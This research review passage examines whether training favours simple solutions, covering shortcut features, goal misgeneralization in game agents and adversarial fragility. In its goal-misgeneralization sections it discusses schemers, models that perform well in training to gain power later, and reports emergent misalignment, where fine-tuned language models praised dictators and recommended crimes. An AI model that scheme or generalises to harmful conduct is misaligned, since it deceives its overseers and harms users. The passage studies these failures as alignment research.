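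Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the function learned by a very wide network with one hidden layer is to rescaling each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their strengths. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. By this rule, the network favors a shortcut with 85% predictivity over a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times as large (the ratio of the μ values, 1.28/1.04). A shortcut with only 60% predictivity needs about five times the core feature's amplification. The rule predicts which feature the network favors but gives little information about how strongly, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the team's measure. The derivation also replaces the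 ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples within each class hardly vary.

The effect also appears in images. The team drew a circle and a square on each image, used their colours as the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. These interventions are better evidence than the fact that networks use backgrounds, because they change how available the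 background is without changing how well it predicts the label.

### Shortcuts in linear networks

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a linear network can learn a shortcut first and still rely on it most after training, which seems to contradict the finding about linear networks. In the paper's model, the examples form clusters, and most belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The Waterbirds dataset has this structure, since 95% of its training pictures show a bird against the matching background.

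Suppose 95% of the examples form one cluster and 5% form another, with centres one unit from the origin in perpendicular directions, and let V be the variance within the clusters. The NTK eigenvalues, which set the speed of learning, are V + 0.95 for the large cluster's direction and V + 0.05 for the small one's. The trained network's weights on the two directions have the sizes

$$\frac{0.95}{V+0.95}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.05}{V+0.05}.$$

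If V is 0.1, the network learns the large cluster's direction seven times as fast and ends with weights of 0.90 and 0.33. If V is 0.001, it learns that direction almost 19 times as fast, but the final weights are nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. The network therefore learns a cue that many examples share early in both cases, but that cue dominates the finished network only if the examples are scattered.

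The two results are compatible because the set-ups differ. Hermann and colleagues make the shortcut stronger in every example, while Lim and colleagues make it appear in more examples. Hermann and colleagues' theory also assumes almost no scatter within a class. Each class is then nearly a single point, so both features always change together and the linear kernel has only one direction to learn. Lim and colleagues allow scatter, and in their formula the final imbalance depends on it.

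The two teams also measure the network against different standards. Lim and colleagues' trained network is the best linear fit to its unbalanced data. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, so their measure would show no bias in Lim's network. The linear network relies on the shortcut because of an imbalance in the data, whereas a non-linear network adds a bias of its own. Both can fail in the same way when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

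Lim and colleagues also use their model to show that the search for a large margin, on which Morwani and colleagues' theorem depends, is not the only cause of shortcuts. One known remedy penalizes large outputs, which stops the network from widening its margin. With squared error, the penalty does not move the decision boundary. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to where squared error would have put it, and that boundary still favours the shortcut.

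Their evidence from real images is weaker. For a pretrained ResNet-18, they measured how well different labellings of the training images aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors. Shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones on both Waterbirds and a celebrity-face dataset, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. The eigenvalues can also be misleading, because a faint cue present in most examples may have a small eigenvalue, and so be learned slowly, but still end up with a large weight.

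### How many examples it takes to switch

Shah and colleagues' networks had enough data to learn the slabs on their own, yet ignored them when the noisy cue was present. Marty and colleagues offer an explanation that makes numerical predictions. They treat training as compression. To transmit N labels to someone who already has the inputs, you can send a model first and then correct its errors. The expected total, apart from a constant that is the same for every model, is

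$$L(p)+N\,d(p),$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and d(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because p's probabilities are not the true ones. An ideal learner picks the model with the smallest total.

Suppose a simple model costs L₁ bits and wastes d₁ per label, and a complex one costs more, L₂, but wastes less, d₂. The totals are equal when L₁ + Nd₁ = L₂ + Nd₂, which gives

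$$N^{*}=\frac{L_2-L_1}{d_1-d_2}.$$

If the complex model takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per label, the switch to it comes at 20,000 examples, where the savings equal the extra description length. It would save only 1,000 bits with 10,000 examples and 4,000 bits with 40,000. Halving the saving per label doubles the number of examples required.

Shah and colleagues' noisy cue leaves this same gap of 0.1 bit per label, because it determines nine labels in ten and the tenth is random, which takes one bit to encode. A network that is still guessing also needs about one bit per label, so a slab feature that takes 2,000 examples to learn by itself requires at most about 2,000 bits. At a saving of 0.1 bit per label, it might need up to 20,000 examples to displace the noisy cue, ten times as many as it takes to learn by itself. This account would explain why a network can fail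 to use a perfect feature that it is able to learn.

Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature carries information. They add up the excess error on new labels until the network has learned the feature. "Simple" here means learnable from few examples by that kind of network, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. They measure L for each feature separately before predicting what happens when the features compete, so the explanation isn't circular.

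One test of these predictions used a version of Colored-MNIST, in which a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. The images come from two environments that pair colours with labels in opposite ways. In the first scenario, three quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour gives the right label 75% of the time, while the digit always does. Using colour alone therefore leaves about 0.8 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones used the digit instead.

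In the second scenario, the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The team also flipped 15% of the labels, which limits the digit to 85% accuracy. Each image has a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at its right edge, drawn from one of 50 patterns belonging to its environment. A network that has memorized all 100 patterns can identify the environment, and the environment and colour together give the label exactly. This rule saves about 0.6 bits per label but takes a lot of data to learn. As the training set grew, the networks first came to rely on the digit and then switched to the watermark.

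More data therefore removed a simple shortcut in one case and introduced a complicated one in the other. The networks still used the simpler feature first. But the complicated shortcut would fail in any environment with unfamiliar watermarks, so a developer who added data until the simple failures disappeared could end up with failures that are harder to spot. The network uses the digit at training-set sizes between the two switches, so limiting the data can make it more reliable outside its training environments.

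Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But all the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the theory covers only models that use one kind of feature at a time, whereas the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point.

New results from Paren's parity experiments partly agree with the crossover formula. In one set, an eight-bit parity that matched the label 85% of the time competed with another parity of varying length and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer learned to use the better feature in every combination. In a harder test, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, neither network learned to use the longer parity when it had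 ten or more bits, unless the short ones had only two. Unlimited fresh examples helped the MLP, but the transformer often did worse with them. An ideal compressor would never do worse with more data, so the crossover formula leaves out how hard it is for gradient descent to find the better model.

### Shortcuts in language models

All of these experiments used features that the researchers had built or at least identified, and most trained small networks from scratch. A large language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a model can switch to them after fewer examples. If so, fine-tuned language models should depend less on simple shortcuts than small networks do, but also pick up complicated shortcuts sooner.

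Pretraining does not remove the problem. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 factual statements. Each subject area had its own grammatical pattern, so the pattern indicated the area. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% when the team put the same facts into another area's pattern. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when the team replaced key words with their opposites but kept the familiar pattern. The largest model handled rewordings within an area much better than the smallest, but was no better with another area's pattern. The team also found drops in GPT-4o, but calls that result speculative because it does not know what GPT-4o was trained on.

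Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found a much less regular effect than the complete reliance on one feature that Shah and colleagues found. They used three methods to train Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. In one dataset, correct answers always included a particular word. Accuracy fell sharply when 90% of the training examples taught the model to reply that a document held no answer. On arithmetic, accuracy often stayed about the same and sometimes rose. This may be because the models could presumably do some arithmetic already, so the correct rule would have required few extra bits. Larger models may have been more robust, but the evidence was inconclusive.

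Commercial models show similar behaviour, though it is harder to trace. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context, and ran it on models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 answered a list of everyday "if" sentences with computer code. Rephrased versions of these prompts typically still failed tens of percent of the time, so the errors didn't depend only on the exact wording. But the prompts came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

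Calling these cues "simple" is mostly intuition, since nobody has measured their availability as Hermann and colleagues did with artificial features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) treats a low loss early in training as a sign that a language model has found the easiest feature in an example. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose of choosing which examples to repeat, but a low loss can't show whether the easy feature was a shortcut or the right one. Murray and colleagues point to another difference from the image experiments. A picture of a bird has a correct label, whereas post-training data show a model examples of refusing or writing code and rarely specify where the behaviour should stop. Often the data contain no perfectly predictive competing cue for the model to switch to.

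The features a model relies on can also change after training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested several models on predicting students' grades from data that included spurious features. All the Claude models tested, along with o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, made worse predictions when they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. A few worked examples in the prompt made every model more accurate, however long it reasoned.

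The small-scale results are therefore useful as a warning about which cues to check in larger models, but their numbers don't carry over. The crossover formula depends on how hard it is for the particular model to learn to use each feature, and for a pretrained language model that depends on what it has already learned. Later training doesn't reliably remove a shortcut. Murray and colleagues traced many of the failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to patterns in its supervised fine-tuning examples that had persisted through subsequent reinforcement learning.

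## Do trained agents adopt the simplest goal that fits their training?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong labels when the shortcut fails. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can keep all its skill in a new environment but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This can happen when several goals earn the same reward throughout training, because nobody can tell which one the agent has learned until it faces a situation where the goals require different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In goal misgeneralization, unlike in reward hacking, the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly on it once the situation changes.

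If optimizers favour simple features, they might also favour simple goals. Experiments with small game-playing agents give this idea some support, but they also show that it is hard to tell which goal is simplest.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It did so somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin still had some influence on its behavior.

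The same thing happened in a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent went to the corner and ignored it. In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

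"Go right" looks simpler than "get the coin", but Langosco and colleagues used the fact that the agent had learned it as evidence that it was easier to learn. They suggest a different explanation for the keys. An agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so collecting them gives it more frequent feedback. Frequent feedback can make a goal easy to learn even if its description is no shorter.

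Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent represents the coin internally. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. When this policy worked from the raw picture, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. When it worked from the agent's internal representation, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's representation apparently did not include the coin. This evidence is indirect, because the second policy could have ignored information that was there, but it suggests that the agent did not learn to recognize coins because going right was enough.

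Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can produce a policy that follows the wrong goal if too few training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most α in average return. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the team explicitly leaves out any preference the network has between goals.

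The experiments suggest that the preference matters, because the same kind of agent gave up one proxy quickly but kept following another after it had become unreliable. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, although an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

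### Colour, shape and an arbitrary channel

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour is a simpler cue than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green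 one, many agents chose the line, as if they were now choosing by shape.

Their explanation is that the agents had learned to detect a single color channel rather than "yellow" or "line". A digital picture has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent could find the target in training by using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When the researchers made the background black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's preference for red or green explained 56% of the variation in choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

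Using one channel is arguably simpler than recognizing a colour that needs two, so the result fits a preference for simple cues, if simplicity is measured on the numbers the agent receives. But two channels were available, and which one an agent used depended largely on the random seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A preference for simplicity can narrow the possible goals without determining which one a particular training run produces.

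### The argument from short descriptions

The theoretical argument is older than these experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on an objective represented inside them. If such a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, it earns the same reward whether its goal is "reach a door" or "reach something red". A complex environment allows many such alternatives to the intended goal, so the intended goal would have the shortest description only by coincidence. If training favours short descriptions, it will usually produce one of the alternatives.

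They illustrate this with evolution. A human who aimed directly at spreading their genes would need an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects reproduction. Goals such as getting food and avoiding pain have much shorter descriptions because they relate directly to the senses.

A second argument in the same paper is about the order of learning, and it doesn't depend on training preferring short descriptions. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts already do. Pursuing the intended goal may require everything that pursuing a proxy requires, plus a model of how the proxy relates to the goal. So a network might become good at pursuing proxies first and acquire the intended goal later, if at all.

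In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a version of the first argument. He asks whether simplicity favours "schemers", models that perform well in training to gain power later. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training could select the simplest. He thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than non-schemers, other things being equal, but doubts that this matters much.

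One difficulty is that a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Changing programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, but that constant may be larger than the difference between two goals. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses to represent a goal, since training at least has to work with those. He also warns against defining a simple goal as one that training is likely to produce, because the claim that training favors simple goals would then be true by definition.

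He then estimates the size of the advantage. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so a goal that avoids one saves at most a millionth of the model's parameters. But a capable model will need the concept of honesty to understand the world, whatever its goal. The only extra parameters it needs are those that make the concept guide its actions, which people sometimes imagine as a pointer to the concept. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, choosing a goal with a shorter label saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

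Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training favors simpler goals. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 parameters are negligible. If each additional bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, a 50-bit advantage favors the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to one. Carlsmith does not assume that training works in the second way, and the game experiments don't test it. The estimate also limits what we can infer about large models from CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues' agent seems to have had no concept of a coin, so the wrong goal saved all the bits needed to represent one. A language model that already has the relevant concepts would save only the difference in length between two pointers to them.

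The argument also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from its knowledge and methods, so that training could replace the goal without changing the rest. Carlsmith doubts this too, and notes that scheming might need extra machinery that offsets the advantage of a simpler goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared two parts of one agent: the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic valued positions beside the end wall most highly, whether or not there was a coin. When the team made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same training, so the agent had no single goal whose length anyone could measure.

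### Narrow and general misalignment

Language models provide a more relevant test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

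The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "do harm". The general rule is arguably shorter, because it doesn't specify when it applies. Both rules fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind would never justify the longer rule's extra length. This differs from the cases where a network switches cues as its training set grows.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on training loss, parameter norm (here, the size of the change to the weights) and stability (how well the behaviour survives disturbances to the weights). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach. Their own experiments are consistent with this. Broad misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. When they fine-tuned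 one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower loss, though they acknowledge that all these runs may have reached the same solution.

The size of a weight change measures distance from a particular starting model, so a solution can be close to that model because pretraining has already prepared it. The general solution therefore doesn't necessarily have a shorter description. The size of the change is more like code length under the starting policy than program length.

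Several experiments support the idea that pretraining makes the general solution easier to learn. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they associate with a "toxic persona". Steering the original model along this direction caused misalignment, and steering fine-tuned models the opposite way suppressed it. Rewarding wrong answers in a single subject also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", because a reward is one number per answer and carries much less information than a written example. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to web text about villains and domination.

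Nadaf identified a set of "persona" directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow solution was available without them. Nadaf also found that the model's loss curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones, so they are not "simple" in the sense of being flat and therefore free to move.

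### When the general solution loses its advantage

The general rule's advantage seems to depend on the instructions that precede the training examples more than it should if the rule won because its description is shorter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. They measured each behaviour's narrowness, meaning how much more often it appeared under its training prompt than under others. The behaviours spread most when the prompt put the model in a state close to its default. Narrowness correlated with distance from the default at 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

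They also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt the same way it does by default, then trained it to flatter under that prompt. The gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 26 percentage points to 5.6. Matching the playful prompt to other characters had a smaller effect. The behaviour was the same each time, so the length of its description can't explain the difference.

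The format of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also tested whether models trained on different harmful data had learned the same general solution. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Models seem to learn one of several general solutions, depending on their data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour spreads further when fine-tuning changes only earlier layers, while flattery spreads about equally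 at any depth.

Models can also learn the narrow solution if the data distinguish it from the general one. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing in carefully selected examples of safe behaviour reduced broad misalignment, while the model still learned to misbehave in the subject it was trained on. These examples distinguish the two solutions, as randomly placed coins do in CoinRun. How well this works is disputed, partly because the standard test is unreliable. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* shows that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured misalignment.

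### Broad misbehaviour without a single goal

None of these language-model experiments shows that fine-tuning gave a model a new goal in the sense that the CoinRun agent had one. That agent competently pursued the end of the level wherever the coin was. The language-model experiments mostly score answers to single questions, and the misbehaviour is uneven. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each model. When the team instead told a model to act as an evil character, harmfulness showed no such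 trend with distance. A model that had simply adopted "do harm" as its goal should behave more like the one playing the evil character.

For large models, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Hubinger and colleagues make. Training that leaves a goal ambiguous can change behaviour far outside the training subject, and the new behaviour tends to be what pretraining has made easy. Nobody has shown that the resulting goal is the one with the shortest description, or measured the description lengths of the competing goals before training. Before fine-tuning began, Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues did predict how far a behaviour would spread, but they measured distances between the model's existing representations, not description lengths.

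## Does a preference for simple solutions make networks easy to fool?

A preference for simple solutions can make a network easy to fool. Researchers have proved this for small networks trained on clustered data, where "simple" means close to linear or having small weights. The simple solution adds up many weak cues, and an attacker can change all of them slightly at once. In the same theoretical models, a different activation function or more detailed labels can remove the weakness.

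### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each number by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every number by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. Attacks on such pictures typically change each number by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. If the weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the score by 0.031 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 would shift it by only about m. Random noise of the same size as the attack shifts the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, noise typically shifts the score by about 1.7m, or 1/55 of the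 attack's effect, where 55 is approximately the square root of 3,072.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity, but designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. To test the idea, they treated a network as linear around each picture and changed every pixel value by ε in the direction that increased the error. For a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, this is the most damaging change of that size, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A non-linear network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked pictures wrong. Training with random noise barely reduced the error (to 86.2%), while training on attacked pictures reduced it to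 17.9%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. A ReLU network is linear in each of many small regions of its input space. The paper found that a picture and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore not exactly linear along that path, but the crossings need not change its overall slope much. The success of such a crude one-step attack suggests that the linear approximation is often good enough to find a direction that fools the network.

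A linear classifier becomes fragile when the sum of its absolute weights is large compared with its usual score, which happens when it relies on many weak cues. Linearity alone does not make it fragile, since a linear classifier that puts all its weight on a single reliable number is hard to fool.

### Tasks where every simple classifier fails

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs tasks where no simple classifier is both accurate and robust, even though a robust classifier exists. In one task, the label is +1 or −1, and each input number independently equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. With 100,000 inputs, their sum averages 2,000 times the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum is wrong less than once in a billion cases. But an attacker who can move each input by 0.5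 can shift the sum by 50,000, enough to reverse its sign.

Using fewer inputs doesn't solve the problem. A classifier that uses one input is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack, because moving +1 or −1 by 0.5 doesn't change its sign. A classifier that adds three inputs is right 51.5% of the time without the attack but only 13% of the time with it, because it is then right only when all three inputs match the label. Nakkiran proves that, for classifiers that add up any chosen set of inputs, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the ordinary error rate approaches zero.

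The robust classifier rounds each input to +1 or −1 before adding, which completely undoes the attack. Rounding is not linear, but it adds only a few words to the classifier's description. Robustness in this task therefore conflicts with linearity but hardly at all with having a short description.

Nakkiran's second task has a much larger gap. The input is a string of bits plus one faint extra number that gives the label directly, while working out the label from the bits takes exponential time. A simple classifier can always get the label right by reading the extra number. Once an attacker erases that number, only a classifier that does the long computation can do better than guessing. Both tasks are artificial, so they show that robustness can require complexity, but not that it does for photographs. They also don't show which classifier training would produce if the network could represent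 both.

### One hundred clusters in two classes

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training can choose the fragile solution when a robust one is available. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a label yⱼ of +1 or −1, and its examples scatter around the centre with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each dimension. The centres must be nearly perpendicular and the clusters not too numerous:

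$$k\Big(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

A robust network for these data needs only k neurons, one for each cluster. Each neuron's weights point toward its cluster's centre, and a negative bias keeps its output at zero for inputs from every other cluster. A small change to an input can therefore affect the network's output through only one neuron. Frei and colleagues prove that this network classifies nearly all inputs correctly and that, when d is large enough, only a perturbation longer than √d/8 can change its answer.

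Training finds something else. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires at least k(ln d)² training examples, though not so many that their number grows faster than certain super-polynomial functions of d. At some point the training loss must fall below 1 divided by the number of examples. If each class contains at least a fraction c of the clusters, then with high probability there is a single vector

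$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\mu_j,\qquad \|z\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}},$$

where η is a positive number and C is a constant, that fools the network in its limit on almost every input. The attacker subtracts z from inputs in the positive class and adds it to inputs in the negative class. The same network classifies almost all unaltered inputs correctly.

The vector z depends only on the data, so it works on every network training could converge to, much like the universal perturbations in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

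A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the centres are exactly perpendicular, the examples have no scatter, and the classifier is linear with weights

$$w=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j.$$

Its score at each centre equals the label, +1 or −1. The length of w is √(k/d), so the shortest change that brings the score to zero has length √(d/k). With d = 10,000 and k = 100 clusters, that length is 10, compared with 100 for the input itself. With 400 clusters, it would be 5.

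For a positive input, this change subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative one. Each cluster's contribution changes only slightly, but the classifier adds up 100 changes of 1% each. The same effect occurs in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, with pixels in place of clusters. A rule that picks the nearest centre would be much harder to fool, because the centres are 141 apart and an attacker would have to move the input half that distance, about 71.

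The numbers illustrate the scaling, but the theorem would apply at this size only if σ were below about 0.0024, which means almost no scatter. The theorem is mainly about very high dimensions.

A lack of data or network capacity doesn't explain the fragility. A wide network can represent the robust solution. Frei and colleagues also point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a robust classifier, so the training data contain enough information.

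### Why training merges the clusters

The proof starts from an earlier result about large-margin bias, which Morwani and colleagues' theorem also uses. Once the loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Under these conditions, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples that activate it. Since the clusters barely overlap, each example must get most of its margin from its own cluster's part of that sum. The parts for different clusters must therefore be similar in size, and the network stays sensitive to all k directions around every input.

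A rough calculation, ignoring biases, shows why small weights favour this solution. Suppose that a neuron for one cluster costs one unit of squared weight. Fifty separate neurons for the 50 clusters of a class then cost 50 units. One neuron that points at the average of the 50 centres can produce the same outputs at those centres for √50, or about 7 units. The preference for small weights therefore favours merging the clusters, even though this makes the network easier to fool. (The theorem is more general than the calculation, because it covers every solution that meets the first-order conditions, including ones that don't have the smallest possible weights.)

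In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that ReLU neurons learn the average direction of each class. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. In their model, which has k clusters in d dimensions, each neuron's weights end up close to an equally weighted sum of the cluster centres in one class. The network then has nearly perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and nearly zero accuracy under attacks of order √(d/k). The proof assumes small starting weights, fixed output weights, exactly perpendicular centres and a dimension that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. The dimension requirement is extreme, but the team observed the same averaging in a simulation with only 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

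### What finer labels change

In the same model, Li and colleagues show that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. They train a network to identify the cluster instead of just the class, then add up its cluster probabilities within each class. Gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the two-class classifier withstands attacks of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

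The finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. The team constructs another network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile, because each neuron combines its own centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Robustness depends on gradient descent finding the separated solution when the network is trained on the finer labels.

They also tested the idea on real images, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch without adversarial examples. The two-class task was to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and five object classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. Networks trained with all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained with two, even though both were tested on the same two-class task.

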